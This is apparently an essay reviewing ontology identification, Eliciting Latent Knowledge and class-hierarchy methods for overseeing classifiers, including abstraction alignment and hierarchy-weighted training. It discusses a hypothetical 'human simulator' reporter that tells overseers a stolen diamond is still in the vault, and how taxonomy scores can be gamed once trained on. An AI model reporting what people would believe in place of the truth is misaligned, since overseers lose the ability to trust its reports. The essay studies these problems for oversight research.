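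Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on alignment, illustrates ontology identification with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. A diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. A program can apply this definition if its model of the world contains carbon atoms. If it later models the world as protons, neutrons and electrons, "carbon" is no longer a basic object in the model, and the program needs a rule for which patterns of particles count as carbon. The designers can't write this rule in advance because they don't know what model the program will arrive at.

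In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) recast the problem as question answering. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, predicts what the vault's cameras will show after a series of actions. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

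Two very different reporters could get all of those cases right. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would say. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is still there. The two disagree only where people would be wrong, and in those cases people's training labels are wrong too.

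The human simulator may even be easier to learn. As the predictor's model becomes more complicated and less like ours, translating it takes more work, while imitating a person's judgement takes about the same amount. This is where the shared-ontology claim would help most. If the predictor already had something close to the human concept of a diamond, translation would be short, and ordinary training might find it. (The theorem on natural latents doesn't guarantee a short translation.)

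### What labels reward

An image classifier is a simple case of the same problem. Its training penalty depends on the label that a person gave, whether or not the label is right. Suppose that people label 80% of a certain kind of tiger photograph "tiger" and 20% "tiger cat", and that the network can't tell which photographs will get which label. If the network puts 0.99 on "tiger" and 0.01 on "tiger cat", its average penalty is

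−0.8 log 0.99 − 0.2 log 0.01 ≈ 0.93.

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the two labels, the average penalty is 0.50, the lowest possible. All of these photographs show tigers, but training rewards the network for predicting how often people will label them as something else.

Medical records provide a real example. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) examined MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital notes that many researchers use to train programs to assign disease and procedure codes. The codes come from ICD-9, the ninth edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Coders sometimes depart from its rules because they lack experience, the system is complicated, or a different code brings a larger insurance payment. A program that learned to predict the coders perfectly would copy these departures from the rules.

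Four professionals compared the codes for 3,372 notes with the official hierarchy of 21,116 categories. They were concerned that codes for "unspecified" conditions appeared together so often, because a good coder asks the doctor for details. They also found very few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a program trained on the collection might do badly in a maternity clinic. The professionals found these faults in the labels without looking at any model.

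A human-like hierarchy is compatible with both a translator, which reports which animal a photograph shows, and a simulator, which predicts what a labeller would write. In both cases, the classifier's near misses will be similar animals. The simulator's will be similar because labellers confuse similar animals, such as tigers and tiger cats. We therefore can't determine from the hierarchy which kind of classifier we have.

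Contrastive networks form recognisable broad groups even though they have no labeller to predict. But they don't answer questions, and training a reporter on human labels to get answers brings back the same ambiguity. Wentworth considered a similar plan for teaching a system human values. A first system would learn about the world without labels, and a second would learn from human data with access to what the first had learned. He gave the plan only a 10–20% chance of working, even if the first system had a simple representation of human values. One danger is that the second system learns how people produced the data instead of human values.

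### Finding the concept

At a minimum, an overseer needs to locate a concept inside the system, rely on it outside the training data, rely on it where people can't check the answer, and keep track of it as the system refines its categories.

If we remove the names from a tree's leaves, its shape may not be enough to locate a concept in a system. Take a balanced tree with eight leaves, in which each of the seven forks has two branches of equal size. Swapping the two branches at any fork leaves the tree's shape unchanged, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to map the tree onto itself. If a system's tree and a human tree both have this shape, we can match their leaves in 128 ways that preserve it. The shape gives no reason to prefer one of these matches, so we might match "beagle" with the system's category for tow trucks.

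The tree still rules out many of the 40,320 ways to assign eight names to eight leaves. The heights at which branches join can rule out more. If all seven heights are different and the two trees agree on them, we can tell all the branches apart except the two leaves within each of the four lowest pairs, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 matches. But models agree much less about exact distances than about which items are close, so the heights may not match.

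Takahashi and colleagues' test, which matched objects without using their names, shows how hard this is in practice. Even with complete tables of distances, which contain more information than a tree, the best model paired only about a quarter of the objects correctly.

Each output of an ImageNet classifier already has a name, so we know which score is for "beagle" and where "beagle" goes in the tree. But an overseer may need a concept that has no output, such as "trapped", and then has to find it among the activations. Labelled examples can help with that search, but a tree of other classes gives at most a rough idea of which classes the concept should be near.

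### Unfamiliar pictures and answers people cannot check

Researchers usually measure a class hierarchy on photographs from the same collection as the training set, but classifiers can do far worse on photographs from other sources. In *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) tested a convolutional network that classified 70.48% of CIFAR-100's test photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 11.70% on new photographs of the same hundred classes from Flickr. A class hierarchy measured on the CIFAR-100 photographs would not have revealed this drop. Some of the Flickr photographs may have been unclear or badly labelled, and newer networks may do better.

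The hierarchy might still be useful if the system could fall back on a broader answer for unfamiliar things. Schwalbe and colleagues tried this with their vision-language models. The program descends the tree as before, but stops if the photograph is less similar to the best branch than nearly all the training photographs that passed the same point were. A model without the class "coach" could then answer "vehicle" instead of "horse".

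Stopping early gives a broader and perhaps more cautious answer. On the larger datasets, this answer was closer to the last correct fork in the model's own tree, but no closer to the correct answer in the human ontology SUMO. For ImageNet, the average distance in SUMO was 4.4 steps with early stopping and 4.0 without it, a small difference compared with the variation between models.

Ordinary hierarchy evidence is almost no help in cases that people can't check, because people must already know what the photographs show to compare a model's tree with a human one. In the example of the thief in the vault, nobody outside the system knows that the diamond is gone, so people can't make that kind of comparison.

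An experimenter could imitate the problem by giving the labellers less information than the network. The labellers could see blurred photographs in which some dolphins look like sharks, while the network trains on sharp copies with the labellers' answers. The experimenter would then test the network on new sharp photographs of dolphins that would look like sharks if blurred. A direct translator would label them "dolphin", and a human simulator would label them "shark". Both networks' trees could place sharks beside dolphins, so the experimenter would have to look at these answers to distinguish the two.

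### Refinements that nest and refinements that cut across

A system that learns more will probably divide the world more finely. If its new classes nest inside the old ones, the overseer can still recover the old ones. When "dog" becomes 120 breeds, the probability of "dog" is the sum of the breeds' probabilities, no matter how common each breed is. Similarly, a program that discovers carbon isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons, can still count them all as carbon because each has six protons.

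New classes can also cut across the old ones. Suppose a system replaces "fish" and "mammal" with classes based on habitat, and its class "large ocean animal" contains 60 sharks and 40 dolphins. From the class alone, we can only say that an animal in it has a 0.6 probability of being a fish. This estimate is right on average, but it doesn't settle whether any particular animal is a fish. In an aquarium with 20 sharks and 80 dolphins, it would be wrong even on average. A probabilistic mapping like de Blanc's can connect the two sets of classes, but only for a given mix of animals, and it can't restore a distinction the new model no longer makes.

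Boggust and colleagues found signs of this kind of grouping in a network trained on CIFAR-100. The dataset puts sharks with the fish, and whales and dolphins with the aquatic mammals. For one photograph, the network split its confidence among "shark", "whale" and "dolphin". The three animals look much alike in the dataset's pictures, which are only 32 pixels across, so blowholes and gills are hard to see. The researchers suggest either training on pictures that show the biological differences or, if only appearance matters, changing the human hierarchy to match. The second option would raise the score without changing the network, so it would be a mistake for an overseer who needs to know which animals breathe air.

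A tree is a poor tool for detecting classes that cut across each other, because clustering can only return nested groups. Experiments in which researchers merge classes, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, don't test for such overlaps either, because the original classes always nest inside the merged ones.

Human categories change too. ICD-10, the successor to ICD-9, made many codes more specific, and these narrower codes can nest inside the old ones. It also moved supplementary codes into the main hierarchy, as Boggust and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper. An overseer who used ICD codes to check a medical program would therefore also have had to translate between two human taxonomies.

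### Checking where a model's uncertainty goes

Class hierarchies are already useful for a more modest task, which is to separate ordinary mistakes from alarming ones. The method that Boggust and colleagues call abstraction alignment compares a model's confidence with a human hierarchy. For each photograph, it adds up the probabilities of the classes below every group, so that "flower" gets the sum for orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. It then measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears at the higher level. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

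H = −Σ v log₂ v,

where the values *v* are the model's probabilities for the classes or groups at one level.

Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy of this prediction is 1.37 bits. If all three classes are trees, the group "tree" gets a probability of 1, the entropy falls to zero, and the hierarchy accounts for all the uncertainty. If the classes belong to three different groups, the entropy stays at 1.37 bits and the hierarchy accounts for none of it. If they are "shark", "whale" and "dolphin", in that order, fish get 0.6 and aquatic mammals get 0.4. The entropy falls to 0.97 bits, so the hierarchy accounts for 29% of the uncertainty.

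Boggust and colleagues applied the method to ResNet20, a small convolutional network that classified 67.7% of CIFAR-100's test photographs correctly. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up to the level of "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty. The earlier version of the paper instead measured the share of wrong answers that become right at the higher level, which was 76% for maples, oaks, palms, pines and willows at the level of "tree".

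The overall result was less favourable. The network was confident in a single class or superclass in nearly half of all its decisions, but in only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it spread its confidence over at least four separate concepts.

The 18% figure measures something different from the finding that about 89% of ResNet-50's errors stayed within the right WordNet group, so the two don't necessarily conflict. ResNet-50's errors only had to stay within one of three very large groups, while CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each. A random wrong answer would fall in the right superclass only 4% of the time (4/99). The 18% also depends on how the network distributes all of its confidence, and the superclass it settles on may be wrong. Some of the superclasses are also arbitrary. CIFAR-100 divides vehicles into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" because every superclass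 must have exactly five members.

Three researchers used the same method on the older language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which had to fill in a missing word, such as a person's occupation. On an existing test that compares one specific answer with one general one, the larger BERT model ranked the specific answer higher for 72% of occupations. The share rose to 82% when the researchers used WordNet to compare every correct specific answer with every more general one. When they compared all correct answers, specific or general, with all wrong occupations, the model's top-ranked answer was correct only about 1% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because with so many wrong answers, one of them is more likely to rank first.

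The researchers also noticed that a model's wrong answers sometimes jointly supported a correct but more general one. For a prompt whose correct answer was "composer", a model chose "photographer" but assigned all of its probability to kinds of artist. One researcher suggested giving the most specific answer that exceeds a set level of confidence, which here would be "artist". The method also revealed odd associations, such as the one between "lawyer" and "painter", that could be easy to miss in a list of wrong answers.

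The method's main limitation for oversight is that it uses a model's output probabilities in place of its internal concepts. If a model is confident and correct, there is no uncertainty to analyse. The two bird classifiers, one relying on wings and the other on the sky, could assign the same probabilities to every test photograph and get the same score. Boggust and colleagues also worked with only seven experts and didn't compare their method with others, so we don't know whether it finds more problems.

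### Penalising distant mistakes

Another use of taxonomies is to train a model to make more sensible mistakes. Olmo and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with

−Σ W(c, j) log p(j),

where *c* is the correct class, *p(j)* is the probability that the network gives to class *j*, and *W(c, j)* is larger for classes that are closer to *c*. For ImageNet, they took the weights from the distances between classes in WordNet and trained an existing network a little further.

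After retraining, the network's accuracy fell from 79.68% to 78.74%. People rated 50 mistakes from each version on a five-point scale from highly unreasonable to highly reasonable, and the average rose from 1.456 to 2.897. The researchers had chosen photographs on which the answers were especially far from the truth, so the gain for a typical mistake is probably smaller. Among the CIFAR-100 photographs that both the original and retrained networks got wrong, the two gave the same answer for about 69%. The retrained network's answer was closer to the truth in WordNet for 18.3% and further away for 12.6%.

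A mistake that looks sensible in WordNet's hierarchy can also be the wrong one to make in practice. Olmo and colleagues imagine a self-driving car in Australia that meets a kangaroo. Mistaking the kangaroo for a boy may look strange, but the car will stop, whereas it may drive on if it mistakes the kangaroo for a bottle. The right penalties for a car's mistakes would therefore depend on what the car does next, and the penalty for confusing kangaroos, boys and cows with one another could be small.

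### When the match becomes the target

Once a model trains on a human taxonomy, agreement with that taxonomy is no longer good evidence about its concepts. Under the weighted penalty, a network that can identify the correct class gets the lowest penalty by giving every class a probability in proportion to its weight. For a beagle, the weights might be 0.80 for "beagle", 0.15 for "terrier" and 0.05 for "tow truck". The network can learn to recognise each class in any way that works and then output that class's weights. If it recognised beagles by the grass around them, it would output the same weights, so its tree would look just as human.

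Schwalbe and colleagues changed hierarchies even more directly, using the small added network to move a finished model's representations. To set the target distances between photographs, they kept most of the original distances, subtracted part of the distance between classes and added the distance between those classes in the chosen tree. They used UMAP to rearrange 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs to fit these targets, and the network learned to make the same moves for other photographs.

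One target was the tree that the same model produced from written descriptions. For a model called FLAVA, the method reduced the distance between the photograph tree and this target to 13% of its original value, and in one example the researchers show, the two trees matched except for swapped branches. For SigLIP, the distance rose to about 106%. When the researchers compared photographs with class averages, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% for FLAVA and from 93% to 82% for SigLIP. With human trees from SUMO as targets, the four models' trees ended up between 11% and 29% closer to the targets.

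The added network receives only FLAVA's old representation, so it can't add information about a photograph that the representation lacks. It may make some information easier to use, but it can also produce a new tree without adding any knowledge about animals or vehicles. Someone who saw only the final tree might conclude that the model had come to share more human concepts, when the researchers had only moved its classes.

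The mixed results show that imposing a hierarchy isn't always easy. A developer may have good reasons to impose one, such as better image search. The danger is in using the same score as both a training target and a safety check. Choosing the best-scoring model from many candidates causes a milder form of this problem. The check should therefore use something that training didn't reward, such as classes absent from the target tree or pictures that separate one criterion from another.

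### What a partial match could save

On a more optimistic view, an overseer can work from even a partial match between a system's categories and ours, because finding the remaining concepts should take fewer examples than it would in a model that shared none of our categories.

Without a tree, we would have to identify seven of the eight classes before we could infer the last one. With the eight-leaf tree, four are enough, provided that the two trees match. Identifying one leaf fixes every fork above it, which reduces the 128 possible matches to 16. Identifying a leaf from the other half reduces them to 4, and identifying one from each of the two remaining pairs reduces them to 2 and then 1. If the system has one class in the wrong place, some of the names we infer will be wrong, so we would need a few more examples to check them.

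There is also evidence that human concepts can be easy to extract from a network that was never trained on them. Ahn and colleagues found this for broad groups such as fruit and mammals. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) adjusted vision models to fit human similarity judgements and reported that the adjusted models also did better on a range of other tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. We would expect this if human-like structure makes human concepts easier to learn, although the test is indirect.

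A direct test would compare models that are equally accurate but differ in how closely their class hierarchies match human ones, and count how many labelled examples it takes to find a new concept in each. It should score the result on pictures where the concept and its likely substitutes would lead to different labels. Otherwise, a model could seem to need few examples only because a crude substitute is easy to find.

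A faster search helps only if it ends at the right concept. Suppose a system represents both "the diamond is in the vault" and "a person would think the diamond is in the vault". If each is true half the time and they differ in one case out of a thousand, the correlation between them is 0.998. Any tree would put them side by side, and a search guided by the tree would quickly find both. To choose between them, the overseer would need a case where they differ and would have to know whether the diamond was actually in the vault.
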